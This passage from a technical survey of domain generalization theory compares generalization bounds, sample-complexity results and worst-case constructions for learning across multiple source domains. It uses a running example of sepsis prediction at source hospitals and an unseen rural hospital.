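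*Learn to Expect the Unexpected* (Garg, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives a shorter argument for why the number of domains matters so much. If we keep one random patient from each source hospital and discard the rest, the remaining $k$ patients are independent draws from the mixture of all hospitals. The average error over hospitals is the error on this mixture, so ordinary learning theory applies, with $k$ examples instead of $km$.

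Garg and colleagues use the many patients per hospital to make computation faster. In one of their settings, each hospital records wrong labels at its own fixed rate, below one half. The learner trains a model at each hospital, uses it to correct the label of one further patient there, and then learns from the corrected patients. Without this grouping, learning is much harder computationally when the noise rate varies from patient to patient. They also give a very fast algorithm for learning decision trees, but it assumes that all of a domain's inputs reach the same leaf of the tree, so each hospital would have only septic patients or only healthy ones. In an experiment on classifying university web pages, removing features that were predictive at one university but not at another improved predictions at universities outside the training set.

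*On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues, first posted in 2022), the retitled 2024 revision of the paper that gave the Rademacher bound, adds results on whether a better algorithm could need fewer domains than pooled ERM. When the domains differ only by covariate shift, the average error of pooled ERM exceeds that of the best hypothesis by an amount of order $1/\sqrt{km} + 1/\sqrt{k}$, and no algorithm has a better rate on every population.

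The lower bound comes from combining two extreme populations. In one, all hospitals are identical, so the learner faces an ordinary problem with $km$ examples. In the other, each hospital has only one kind of patient, so its $m$ records are copies of each other and the learner effectively has $k$ examples. Real hospitals resemble neither extreme, so a special algorithm may well do better than pooled ERM on realistic populations, but proving this would require a further assumption about how the domains vary.

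Gouk and colleagues also give a high-probability upper bound that omits the allowance for an unlucky sample of hospitals, and this bound is false as stated. Consider a class whose only hypothesis is right about every patient at half of the hospitals and wrong about every patient at the others. The class's complexity terms are zero, and the hypothesis has an average error of one half. With three source hospitals, there is a 1/8 chance that all of them come from the half where the hypothesis is right. If each supplies enough patients, the bound then puts the average error near zero, so it fails more often than the 5% that 95% confidence allows. The calculations here use the 2022 version because it includes the missing term.

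### From the average to most domains

Li and colleagues convert their average bound into a high-probability one with Cantelli's inequality, which limits how far a random quantity is likely to exceed its mean. If a predictor's error has mean $\mu$ and variance $v$ over the population of domains, then on all but a share $\gamma$ of them

$$\text{err}_D(h) \leq \mu + \sqrt{\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,v}.$$

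The variance is unknown, but it has a simple upper limit. An error lies between 0 and 1, so its square is at most the error itself, and

$$v = \mathbb{E}[\text{err}_D(h)^2] - \mu^2 \leq \mu - \mu^2 = \mu(1-\mu).$$

This expression increases with $\mu$ up to one half. So if the mean is at most $A \leq 1/2$, for example by the bound above, the variance is at most $A(1-A)$.

With $A = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, the bound is $0.1 + \sqrt{19 \times 0.09} \approx 1.41$, which is again uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. No other inequality could give a useful bound from this average error alone, because a predictor that is wrong about every patient at one hospital in ten, and right about all others, also has an average error of 0.1. A nontrivial guarantee for 95% of hospitals requires an average error below 5%. Even then, Cantelli's inequality with this variance is weaker than Markov's.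 At $A = 0.01$, Cantelli's inequality bounds the error at 95% of hospitals by 0.44, while Markov's bounds it by 0.20.

Cantelli's inequality is useful only if the variance is much smaller than this limit. If the error averages 0.1 across hospitals with a standard deviation of 0.02, the inequality gives a bound of about 0.19 for 95% of them. But it requires the variance over the whole population, and, as Li and colleagues point out, making the errors similar at the available sources does not necessarily make them similar elsewhere.

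### How many source domains are enough

Dwork and colleagues, in the paper on how many domains suffice, prove a high-probability guarantee without first bounding the average error. They assume that some hypothesis $h^*$ in the class, called a universal predictor, has error at most $\tau - \alpha$ on every domain in the population, where $\tau$ is the error users will tolerate and $\alpha$ is a margin. With $\tau = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, $h^*$ must have error at most 0.2 on every domain. It need not be the best hypothesis for any one domain, and the theorem needs no other assumption about how the domains are related.

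The learner uses min-max ERM, which picks the hypothesis whose largest measured error over the source domains is smallest:

$$\hat{h} = \arg\min_{h\in\mathcal{H}} \max_{i\leq k} \widehat{\text{err}}_{D_i}(h).$$

Pooled ERM can fail here even with unlimited data. Suppose there are only two hypotheses, one with error 0.3 on every domain and another with error 0 on half of the domains and 0.5 on the rest. Pooled ERM chooses the second because its average error is lower, at 0.25, but its error exceeds the goal of 0.3 on half of all domains. Min-max ERM chooses the first if at least one source comes from the half where the second has error 0.5, which happens with 97% probability for five random sources. This is consistent with the finding that pooled ERM has the best possible rate for the average error, since the second hypothesis is better on average.

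The number of source domains that min-max ERM needs depends on what Dwork and colleagues call the domain shattering dimension. The hypothesis class shatters a set of domains if, for every way of dividing the set into two groups, some hypothesis has error below $\tau-\alpha$ on every domain in the first group and above $\tau$ on every domain in the second. The dimension $d$ is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

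Suppose that each of 1,000 hospitals has its own analyser, and that an almost perfect rule $g$ exists. If, for every set of analysers, the class contains the rule that follows $g$ but reverses the diagnosis for those analysers, then the class shatters all 1,000 hospitals. A rule's success at 999 of them would then imply nothing about its error at the last. At the other extreme, if no hypothesis's error differs by more than $\alpha$ between any two hospitals, the class cannot shatter two hospitals, so the dimension is at most 1, however complicated the class is.

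The main theorem states that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of new domains on which $\hat{h}$ has error above $\tau$ is at most of order

$$\frac{d\log^2 k + \log(1/\delta)}{k}.$$

A class with $M$ hypotheses shows why. Suppose for simplicity that the learner knows the true errors at the sources, and say that a hypothesis fails at a hospital if its error there is above $\tau$. A hypothesis that fails at more than a share $\gamma$ of hospitals has probability at most $(1-\gamma)^k$ of not failing at any of $k$ random sources. The chance that the class contains a hypothesis that fails this widely but at none of the sources is therefore at most $M(1-\gamma)^k$. For ten hypotheses and $\gamma = 0.1$, 51 source hospitals bring this bound below 5%. With three source hospitals and the same 5% level, a hypothesis that fails at none of them could still fail at up to 83% of hospitals.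 This share falls as $1/k$, faster than the $1/\sqrt{k}$ of the average bounds, because the learner only has to see a bad hypothesis fail at one source, not measure how often it fails.

For infinite classes, Dwork and colleagues turn each hypothesis into a function on domains that is 1 where the hypothesis's error is above $\tau$, 0 where it is below $\tau-\alpha$, and undefined in between. Domains serve as the examples, and $d$ is the VC dimension of these functions. If the estimated errors are accurate enough, the universal predictor ensures that the function for $\hat{h}$ is 0 on every source.

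We now draw a second set of $k$ domains. A hypothesis that fails on more than a share $\gamma$ of the population will, with probability at least $1/2$, fail on more than $\gamma k/2$ of the new set. If we shuffle all $2k$ domains and split them again, the probability that none of these failures lands in the first set is at most $(1-\gamma/4)^k$. The remaining step is to count the patterns of success and failure that the class can produce on $2k$ domains. For ordinary functions there would be around $k^d$. The undefined values raise the known upper bound to about $k^{d\log k}$, which is the source of the second logarithm.

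The proof uses the universal-predictor assumption only to ensure that training finds a hypothesis with error below $\tau-\alpha$ at every source. After training, the source hospitals can check this with held-out patients. If the check succeeds, the rest of the proof holds whether or not a universal predictor exists for the whole population. If even the best hypothesis has error clearly above $\tau-\alpha$ at some source, the data refute the assumption.

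Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that the dimension $d$, like the VC dimension, is generally difficult to compute. But they prove that it is at most of order $\text{VCdim}(\mathcal{H}) \cdot \log(1/\alpha)$. Shattering $s$ domains takes $2^s$ hypotheses, every two of which differ in error by more than $\alpha$ on some domain. A sample of order $s/\alpha^2$ records from each domain is enough to detect these differences, so the hypotheses label the combined sample of order $s^2/\alpha^2$ records in $2^s$ different ways. A class of VC dimension $v$ can label $N$ records in only about $N^v$ ways, and taking logarithms bounds $s$.

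The factor $\log(1/\alpha)$ is unavoidable. The lactate rules have VC dimension 1, but 16 cut-offs can shatter four domains with a margin of 0.01, and 128 cut-offs can shatter seven with a margin of 0.001. This is possible because the error at a hospital can rise above 0.3 and fall back many times as the cut-off increases, and each hospital can have its own pattern.

Any class that is learnable on one domain, in the sense of ordinary learning theory, therefore also generalizes across domains under this assumption. But the VC dimension of a large neural network can run into the millions, and a guarantee based on it would require a similar number of hospitals. Only a proof that the domains are similar, so that $d$ is much smaller than the VC dimension allows, could reduce that number.

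Dwork and colleagues also ask whether another algorithm could need fewer domains. For some families one can, but for a rather artificial reason. If the learner knows in advance which domains are possible, and no two of them share any inputs, it already knows the best label for every input and needs no source data, even if $d$ is large. The lower bound therefore applies to a slightly larger family, which includes a twin for each domain in a shattered set. The twin has the labels reversed and is mixed with cases that every hypothesis gets right. No predictor does well on both a domain and its twin, so a learner that has not seen which of the two belongs to the population has to guess.

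The larger family has the same dimension $d$. Any algorithm that succeeds on it with probability above three quarters must leave at least $\min(d/(16k), 1/8)$ of the domains unprotected. If $d = 100$, protecting 95% of domains takes at least 125 sources. The upper and lower bounds do not match exactly, because the lower bound concerns a stricter target. With $\tau = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, it applies to algorithms that guarantee an error below 0.22, while min-max ERM guarantees 0.3. Dwork and colleagues leave open whether unlabelled target data, as used in the method of Blanchard and colleagues, would reduce the number of domains a learner needs.

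### Minimizing a quantile of the error

Min-max ERM selects the model with the lowest error on its worst source hospital, so a single unusual hospital can determine the choice. Eastwood and colleagues propose quantile risk minimization, which selects the predictor with the lowest error bound that holds on a chosen share $1-\gamma$ of domains. In the example with two hypotheses, it selects the one with errors 0 and 0.5 if users want to protect half of the domains or fewer, because that hypothesis has zero error on the better half. If they want to protect more than half, it selects the one with error 0.3 everywhere.

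The learner has only $k$ measured errors for each predictor. The algorithm replaces each error with a small bell curve, adds up the curves to estimate the distribution of errors over the population, and minimizes the chosen quantile of this estimate. The smoothing allows for errors larger than any at the sources. Eastwood and colleagues prove that the estimated quantile approaches the true one for all predictors at once as the numbers of domains and of patients per domain grow, but they note that a tight bound requires many domains.

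A single fixed predictor shows how many sources are needed. The largest of $k$ independent errors is above the 95% quantile with probability $1 - 0.95^k$, which is only 14% with three sources and takes 59 sources to reach 95%. With fewer, the estimate of a high quantile depends heavily on the width of the bell curves used to smooth the source errors. Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that each rule for choosing the width makes an assumption about how bad unseen domains may be. Their algorithm outperformed existing methods on several benchmarks, but with a handful of sources its 95% quantile depends too much on this assumption to be much of a guarantee.

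### A bound that depends on curvature

All of these bounds treat domains as unrelated points in a population. *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) adds a distance between domains. A neural network maps each input to a point in its representation space, so each domain becomes a distribution of points in that space. The distance between two domains is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other.

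Two numbers describe the geometry. The first, $C$, measures how strongly the density of any target domain can differ from that of the average domain, and equals 1 if all domains are the same. The second, $K$, is a lower limit on the curvature of the space, which must be positive, as on a sphere. Positive curvature ensures that domains with similar densities are also close in distance, and a loss that changes only gradually with distance then has similar averages on both. Under covariate shift, Wang and colleagues obtain a bound on the average error in which the allowance for an unlucky sample of domains is of order

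$$\sqrt{\frac{(C-1)\ln(2/\delta)}{kK}}.$$

This term shrinks with more curvature or more similar domains. The other terms, which cover the complexity of the class and the sampling of patients, remain.

The curvature argument improves on the ordinary one only if the curvature $K$ is greater than $8(C-1)$, which is 8 if the largest value of $C$ is 2. In the proof, exchanging one source domain for another changes the average error on the sources by at most $2\sqrt{2(C-1)/K}$ divided by $k$, but for any loss between 0 and 1, this change is at most $1/k$ anyway. The value of $K$ also depends on the scale of the representation. Shrinking all distances to a tenth multiplies $K$ by 100 but makes the loss ten times as sensitive to distance, so $K$ is comparable between networks only if this sensitivity is the same.

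The hospitals know $k$ and can estimate the complexity terms from source data, at least for simple classes. Source data can suggest values for $C$ and $K$ but cannot confirm them, because both depend on unseen domains. $C$ covers every possible target, and the condition on $K$ involves the average distribution over all domains. Unlabelled data from the rural hospital would help to estimate the value of $C$ for that hospital alone, and comparing densities is difficult when a representation has hundreds of dimensions.

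Wang and colleagues tested the effect of curvature by training networks whose representations lie on spheres, where a smaller radius means a higher curvature. On three image benchmarks, smaller spheres usually came with a smaller gap between target error and source error. The main exception was when photographs were the target in PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Adding source domains also usually narrowed the gap. A narrow gap does not necessarily mean few mistakes, since a model that guesses at random has no gap. The experiments set the curvature of each sphere, which is not the same as measuring $K$ for the whole space with its distribution of inputs.

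### Whether the next domain comes from the same population

Even with thousands of source hospitals and a small enough dimension, these proofs apply only if the rural hospital is another independent draw from the same population as the sources. The sources themselves may not be independent. Thirty hospitals in five chains, where each chain has one central laboratory, may provide little more information than five independent domains. Someone who knows the hospitals can discover this, but the bound will look just as strong as it would for thirty unrelated hospitals.

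Unlabelled data can sometimes cast doubt on the assumption that the target comes from the same population as the sources. If the rural hospital and the $k$ sources are independent draws from one population, the rural hospital has the highest average lactate with probability $1/(k+1)$. This is 5% with 19 sources, so a record average would be some evidence against a common population, but with three sources it is 25%, and a record would be only weak evidence. An ordinary average does not confirm the assumption, since the relation between readings and sepsis at the rural hospital may still differ from that at every source.

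Even if the assumption is true, the unprotected share $\gamma$ need not be spread evenly across types of hospital. If small rural hospitals make up 4% of the population, a model may work at 95% of all hospitals and fail at every small rural one. Ensuring that the model works at at least half of the small rural hospitals would require $\gamma$ to be at most 0.02.

If the future users come from a somewhat different population than the sources, a weaker guarantee can still hold as long as the mismatch is limited. For example, if no kind of hospital is more than five times as common among the users as in the population that supplied the sources, the model fails at a share of at most $5\gamma$ of users. But no finite limit exists if some users are of a kind that could never have become a source, for example because the developers only approached hospitals with electronic records going back ten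 years. Ruling this out requires knowing how the developers recruited the hospitals, which the patients' data do not record.

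## Sources and targets chosen by an adversary

A developer who doesn't know how the source hospitals were selected has no good reason to treat them as a random sample. In the paper on rural readiness, Dwork and colleagues therefore drop the meta-distribution and assume nothing about how targets relate to sources, so an adversary may pick every hospital, including the rural one. Deng and colleagues, who first posed the question, saw it partly as a matter of fairness, because data are plentiful in populous areas while remote populations may supply none.

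The argument with two possible worlds shows that no learner can guarantee a low error at the rural hospital in this setting. Dwork and colleagues instead set a competitive goal, which they call adversarial domain generalization. Their setup has a hypothesis class $\mathcal{H}$ of VC dimension $d$ and two error levels $\alpha < \beta$. They assume only that some hypothesis $f^*$ in $\mathcal{H}$ has error at most $\alpha$ at every source, so $f^*$ may still be useless at the target.

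Each source rules out every hypothesis whose error there exceeds $\beta$. The survivors form the benchmark:

$$\mathcal{B} = \{f \in \mathcal{H} : \text{err}_{D_i}(f) \leq \beta \text{ for every } i = 1, \dots, k\}.$$

From labelled source records, the learner must produce a model $\hat{f}$ that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, satisfies

$$\text{err}_{D'}(\hat{f}) \leq \max_{f\in\mathcal{B}} \text{err}_{D'}(f) + \varepsilon \quad \text{for every target } D'.$$

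The goal is a model that performs at most $\varepsilon$ worse than the worst survivor on any domain. Any survivor meets this goal, so it is enough to find one.

Let $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.1$, and suppose again that the rural hospital uses an analyser that no source hospital owns. Suppose rule $g$ has error 0.04 everywhere, and $g'$ reverses $g$ whenever the record lists that analyser. Both rules survive, and $g'$ has error 0.96 at the rural hospital, so the guarantee gives no useful bound there. If a single source hospital used the same analyser for all its patients, its data would rule out $g'$. Only $g$ would then survive, and the model's error at the rural hospital would be at most $0.04 + \varepsilon$.

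The number of sources matters much less than their variety. A thousand identical hospitals rule out exactly the hypotheses that one of them would.

Source data alone support no stronger guarantee than competing with the worst survivor. If $\beta = \alpha$, even someone who knew the source distributions perfectly would know only that $f^*$ is one of the survivors. If two survivors disagree on some kind of patient, the argument with two possible worlds applies to a hospital that treats only such patients. A model that gives them a fixed label could be wrong about every patient there, and no model can guarantee an error below one half.

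### What the guarantee costs in records

Dwork and colleagues prove that, for the hardest classes of VC dimension $d$, the total number of source records needed is, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\frac{\beta}{(\beta-\alpha)^2} \cdot k\left(d + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

The first factor is roughly the number of records needed to distinguish an error of $\alpha$ from an error of $\beta$. On $n$ records, the expected numbers of mistakes differ by $(\beta-\alpha)n$, while chance moves the count by about $\sqrt{\beta n}$. The difference becomes detectable once $n$ reaches about $\beta/(\beta-\alpha)^2$. For $\alpha = 0.05$, that is 40 records if $\beta$ is 0.1 but 600 if $\beta$ is 0.06, so a more selective benchmark requires more data. The allowance $\varepsilon$ does not appear because no value below one quarter makes the hardest cases easier.

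The factor $k$ disappears if the benchmark is a little more lenient. The relaxed benchmark keeps every hypothesis whose error exceeds $\beta$ at no more than a share $\gamma$ of the sources. For $\gamma$ between $1/k$ and $1/4$, the number of records becomes

$$\frac{\beta}{(\beta-\alpha)^2} \cdot \frac{1}{\gamma}\left(d + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

Suppose there are 1,000 source hospitals and the class consists of linear rules on 99 measurements, so that $d = 100$. If $\delta = 0.05$ and we ignore constants and logarithmic factors, the strict benchmark needs about 4.1 million records, or 4,100 per hospital. The relaxed benchmark with $\gamma = 0.01$ allows a hypothesis to fail at up to ten hospitals and needs about 410,000 records in total. With 100,000 hospitals, the strict benchmark would need about 410 million records, while the relaxed one would still need about 410,000 and would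 not require the learner to contact every hospital.

The relaxation that allows this saving can also weaken the guarantee. If ten or fewer of the 1,000 hospitals own the rural analyser, the relaxed benchmark does not rule out $g'$, and the guarantee at the rural hospital is again no better than 0.96. Dwork and colleagues motivate the relaxation by noting that a few sources may be anomalous, in which case ignoring them is sensible. But the few unusual sources may also be the only ones that resemble the rural hospital.

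### Why rare failures are expensive to find

The lower bound comes from a search for one hidden test. Suppose each record contains $kM+1$ yes-or-no test results, and each hypothesis outputs one of them as its prediction. One test, unknown to the learner, has error $\alpha$ at every source hospital. The others form $k$ blocks of $M$ tests, one block for each hospital. Each of these tests has error slightly above $\beta$ at its block's hospital and $\alpha$ at the others, so only the hidden test has error at most $\beta$ at every hospital.

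At the target, all test results are independent coin tosses, and the diagnosis always equals the hidden test's result. Every other test gives the wrong diagnosis for about half of the patients. A model with error below one quarter therefore agrees with the hidden test more often than with any other, so finding such a model in effect identifies the hidden test.

Only records from hospital $s$ help identify the hidden test among the $M$ tests in that hospital's block. Identifying it takes on the order of $\frac{\beta}{(\beta-\alpha)^2}\log M$ records from that hospital. Each of the $k$ hospitals requires this many, so the numbers add up. With $M$ about $2^d/k$, the class has VC dimension at most $d$ and $\log M$ is of order $d$. A similar argument with two candidate tests gives the term $\log(1/\delta)$. The bound holds even if the learner decides after each record which hospital to sample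 next.

For $d = 100$, the construction requires about $10^{30}$ tests per patient, so a realistic class may need far fewer records than the bound suggests.

Under the relaxed benchmark with $\gamma = 0.01$, every test in this example survives because each fails at only one hospital in 1,000. The adversary can make the problem hard again only by repeating each source at least 11 times, which limits it to 90 different sources.

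The algorithms use the same fact. For the strict benchmark, the learner can sample each hospital separately and keep the hypotheses whose measured error is at most $(\alpha+\beta)/2$ at all of them. For the relaxed benchmark, it only has to rule out hypotheses that fail at 11 or more hospitals. One algorithm merges the records of every possible group of 11 and applies the same cut-off to each merged set. A hypothesis that fails at 11 hospitals has an average error above $\beta$ on that group, whereas $f^*$ has an average error of at most $\alpha$ on every group. Each group receives 1.1% of all records, compared with 0.1% for a single hospital, so the learner needs about a tenth as many records in total. But there are about $2 \times 10^{25}$ groups, so nobody could run this algorithm as described.

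The other algorithm repeatedly picks a hospital at random, draws a small batch of records there, and notes which hypotheses have a measured error above the cut-off. It returns the hypothesis that exceeds the cut-off least often. This algorithm does not use the groups, but finding the best hypothesis in a large class can still be slow, and Dwork and colleagues do not consider computing time.

### Guarantees for the observed hospitals only

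Multi-distribution learning aims only for a predictor that works at the $k$ hospitals that supplied the data. The predictor's worst-hospital error may be at most $\varepsilon$ above the lowest that any one hypothesis achieves. *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) proves that order $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$ records are enough, up to logarithmic factors, and *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (2023) gives nearly the same bound. With $d = 100$ and $k = 1{,}000$, $d + k$ is 1,100, while $dk$ is 100,000.

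The sum is easiest to explain when some hypothesis is perfect at every hospital. *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet, 2026) describes a method that works in rounds. The learner trains a model on a mixture of all hospitals until its average error is at most $\varepsilon/2$, so at most half of the hospitals can have an error above $\varepsilon$. It then tests the model at each hospital, which takes about $1/\varepsilon$ records per hospital, however rich the class is. The learner assigns the model to the hospitals where it works and starts again with the rest. Ten rounds are enough for 1,000 hospitals. Each round needs one training set, whose size depends on $d$, and a small test set from each remaining hospital.

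This method may give different hospitals different models, which doesn't help a hospital outside the group. Zhang and colleagues obtain a single predictor through a game between a learner and an adversary. The learner picks the best hypothesis for the current mixture of hospitals, and the adversary shifts weight towards the hospitals where that hypothesis does badly. Reusing records from earlier rounds reduces the number of new records needed. The final predictor chooses at random among the hypotheses from all rounds, and its average error at the worst observed hospital is at most $\varepsilon$ above the lowest worst-hospital error that any single hypothesis achieves.

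This averaging is harmless at the sources but can cause large errors elsewhere. In the example with the hidden test, a predictor that ignores the training data and repeats a randomly chosen test for each patient has an error of about 0.0501 at every source, almost as good as the hidden test's 0.05, yet it is wrong about half the time at the target. Zhang and colleagues show that if the learner must return one fixed hypothesis from the class, the number of samples needed can rise to order $dk/\varepsilon^2$, with the same product of $d$ and $k$ as in the strict bound for rural readiness.

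Dwork and colleagues avoid the product when the class contains every majority vote of its hypotheses and $\beta > 2\alpha$. They find a survivor with order $(d+k+\log(1/\delta))/(\beta-2\alpha)^2$ records by taking a majority vote of the hypotheses that multi-distribution learning produces. The vote is wrong only when at least half of these hypotheses are wrong, so its error is at most twice their average error.

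The lactate rules satisfy this condition because a vote among cut-offs is also a cut-off, but with $d = 1$ there is little room for improvement. A class that can assign any label to each of 100 patient types also satisfies it, with $d = 100$, but linear rules on several measurements do not.

Noisy labels make even the observed hospitals more expensive. Suppose that one hypothesis is the best possible at every hospital, but a quarter of the recorded diagnoses are wrong. A single hospital still needs only order $d/\varepsilon$ records. For $k$ hospitals, Hanashiro and colleagues prove that the cost is at least of order

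$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon} + k\cdot\min\left\{\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}, \frac{d}{\varepsilon}\right\}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, checking a model at one hospital means distinguishing an error of 25% from one of 26%. This takes thousands of records, whereas about a hundred would be enough if the labels were clean.

### If the hospitals are a random sample after all

The relaxed benchmark also helps when the sources and the target do come from one meta-distribution. Dwork and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every hypothesis in the relaxed benchmark has error above $\beta + \eta$ on a share of new hospitals no larger than

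$$\gamma + C\left(\sqrt{\gamma a} + a\right), \qquad a = \frac{d_{\text{dom}}\log^2(2k) + \log(2/\delta)}{k}.$$

Here $\eta$ is a small margin, $C$ is a constant and $d_{\text{dom}}$ is the domain shattering dimension. The number of hospitals must still be large compared with this dimension, but the number of records can be much smaller. In Dwork and colleagues' earlier paper on how many domains suffice, the analysis of min-max ERM requires accurate error estimates at every source, so the total number of records grows with $k \cdot d$. With the relaxed benchmark, the total grows with $d/\gamma$, but $\gamma$ adds to the share of unprotected hospitals.

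This result concerns each survivor separately. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common hospitals, each with its own analyser, and for each analyser the class contains a rule that fails only on that analyser. Each of these rules works at 99.9% of hospitals, but every hospital has a rule that fails there. The worst survivor may do very badly at the rural hospital even though the chosen model very probably works there. So the random-sample assumption, if it holds, can justify much more confidence in the model than the competitive guarantee does.

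### A few diagnosed patients from the target

A rural hospital might be able to supply some diagnosed patients of its own. Surprisingly, in the worst case this does not reduce the need for source data until the rural sample reaches the order of

$$\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

which is about the number needed to train a model on rural patients alone. For $d = 100$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is about 10,300 patients, leaving out constants. If every survivor is perfect at the target, $\varepsilon$ replaces $\varepsilon^2$ and the number falls to about 1,030.

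To prove this, Dwork and colleagues change the target in the hidden-test example so that the diagnosis agrees with the hidden test only somewhat more than half of the time, by a margin proportional to $\varepsilon$. Each rural record then carries information of order $\varepsilon^2$, too little for a small sample to identify the hidden test among so many.

A small rural sample can still reveal that a finished model fails, and it can help to choose among the surviving models once the source data have left only a few. In the analyser example, a handful of rural diagnoses would separate $g$ from $g'$. They would not make the survivors easier to find, but they could lead to a much better model than the worst survivor.

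Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, study a similar method for one source and one target. Among hypotheses that do well on the source, it picks the one with the lowest error on the target sample. Their analysis assumes that the same hypothesis is best for both source and target. It also assumes that a hypothesis whose target error exceeds the best by $x$ has a source error that exceeds the best by at least an amount of order $x^\rho$, where $\rho$ is called the transfer exponent. With clean labels and $\rho = 2$, 10,000 source records are about as informative as 100 target records. The method achieves the best possible rate without being given $\rho$. Up to a constant factor, using only the more informative of the two samples would give the same rate.

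With many sources, the learner must also work out which ones are informative. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) showed that, in general, no method using only the data can match one that knows how the sources rank, but its proof required small samples from each source. Hanneke and Xu (2026), in *When More Data Doesn't Help*, extend the result to samples of any size, provided the number of sources grows exponentially with the sample size. The result holds even though all sources and the target share the same best hypothesis. They conclude that better methods will need outside information, such as which data sets are less contaminated or which sources are more relevant to the target.

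### What the hospitals can check

The source hospitals can check the assumption behind rural readiness on held-out patients. If a model from the class has error at most $\beta$ at every source, it is a survivor, so the competitive guarantee holds whatever method produced the model. The number of held-out patients needed does not depend on $d$, because only one model is tested.

But the check does not show how large the worst survivor's error is at the rural hospital. That error depends heavily on the hypothesis class, since a richer class can only add survivors. In the example with cats and dogs, the rule that swaps the labels when the pixel is yellow survives, so the guarantee is empty for pictures with a yellow pixel, even if training would never produce that rule. A useful guarantee therefore requires a class narrow enough to exclude such rules, or sources varied enough that each such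 rule fails on at least one of them.

Unlabelled rural records can show that a guarantee is weak. If two surviving classifiers disagree on 30% of rural patients, at least one has an error rate of at least 15% on rural patients. Agreement would be less conclusive, because all the surviving classifiers could be wrong about the same patients.

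## Targets close to the sources, or mixtures of them

An adversary who can pick any target can make a model fail, but the model's error is more limited when the target closely resembles the sources. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) made this precise for one source $D$ and one target $D'$. Its domain adaptation bound, which can be proved in a few lines, limits the target error to at most the sum of the source error, a divergence $d$ and a joint error $\lambda$.

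Let $h^*$ be the predictor whose errors on the source and the target add up to $\lambda$. If a model $h$ mislabels a rural patient, then either $h^*$ mislabels the same patient or the two predictors disagree, so

$$\text{err}_{D'}(h) \leq \text{err}_{D'}(h^*) + \Pr_{D'}[h(x) \neq h^*(x)].$$

In symbols, the divergence is

$$d(D, D') = \max_{h, h' \in \mathcal{H}} \big|\Pr_{D}[h(x) \neq h'(x)] - \Pr_{D'}[h(x) \neq h'(x)]\big|.$$

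So the share of patients on whom $h$ and $h^*$ disagree is at most $d$ higher at the rural hospital than at the source. At the source they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which has probability at most $\text{err}_D(h) + \text{err}_D(h^*)$. Putting these together gives

$$\text{err}_{D'}(h) \leq \text{err}_D(h) + d(D, D') + \lambda.$$

If $h$ is wrong for 4% of source patients, $h^*$ is wrong for 2% of source patients and 3% of patients at the rural hospital, and $d$ is 0.05, then $h$ is wrong for at most 14% of patients at the rural hospital.

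A more familiar measure, the total variation distance, compares the two domains on every set of inputs, not just those where two predictors disagree. Ben-David and colleagues avoided it because no finite sample can estimate it accurately for arbitrary distributions, and because it includes differences that affect no predictor in the class. When the source analysers report only odd last digits and the rural analyser reports only even ones, the total variation distance is 1, but $d$ for the lactate rules is 0.001.

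### Estimating the divergence with a classifier

To estimate $d$, one can train a classifier on unlabelled records from both hospitals to tell which hospital each record came from. If it misidentifies a share $e_1$ of source patients and a share $e_2$ of rural patients, the probability of the set of inputs it assigns to the source hospital differs between the two hospitals by $1 - e_1 - e_2$. This difference is 0.2 if the classifier is wrong about 40% of each group, and zero if it guesses at random.

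The classifier has to be able to pick out the regions where two predictors disagree, which are intervals for the lactate rules. Suppose all source readings lie between 1 and 3, while half of the rural readings are below 1 and half are above 3. A classifier with a single cut-off measures a difference of only 0.5, but one that can pick out the interval from 1 to 3 measures a difference of 1.

For most classes, finding the best such classifier is computationally intractable, so a trained classifier gives only a lower limit on $d$, whereas the bound needs an upper one. Ben-David and colleagues trained linear models to judge whether Amazon reviews were positive, with clothing reviews as the target. Even the lower limit on $d$ was well above one half for book and DVD reviews, which made the bound's numerical value useless. Still, sources with a larger estimated divergence led to higher target errors.

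They ignored $\lambda$ in this experiment because a classifier that weighs words of praise against words of complaint probably works for every product. Estimating $\lambda$ accurately would have taken enough labelled clothing reviews to train on those instead.

### Mixtures of the sources

The target may resemble a mixture of the sources more than it resembles any single one. If one source hospital treats only children and another only adults, a target hospital with equal numbers of both differs a lot from each source but may be identical to an equal mixture of the two.

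Suppose that the target is exactly such a mixture, $D' = \sum_i \pi_i D_i$, where the weights $\pi_i$ are non-negative and add up to 1. Drawing a patient from $D'$ is the same as picking source $i$ with probability $\pi_i$ and then drawing one of its patients, diagnosis included. Therefore

$$\text{err}_{D'}(h) = \sum_i \pi_i\, \text{err}_{D_i}(h) \leq \max_i \text{err}_{D_i}(h).$$

A predictor with error at most $\varepsilon$ on every source has error at most $\varepsilon$ on every mixture of them. This guarantee holds without a divergence term, $\lambda$ or any limit on the hypothesis class. The hospitals can check the source errors on held-out patients.

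The argument works for any average over patients, but not for the AUROC, which compares pairs of patients. Suppose a model scores septic patients 2 and non-septic patients 1 at one hospital, and scores septic patients 4 and non-septic patients 3 at another. Its AUROC is 1 at both. In an equal mixture, it ranks septic patients from the first hospital below non-septic patients from the second, so the AUROC falls to 0.75.

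Distributionally robust optimization chooses the model whose expected loss is smallest under the worst distribution in a stated set. In group distributionally robust optimization, the set contains all mixtures of the sources. Since the worst mixture puts all its weight on the worst source, group distributionally robust optimization has the same objective as min-max ERM.

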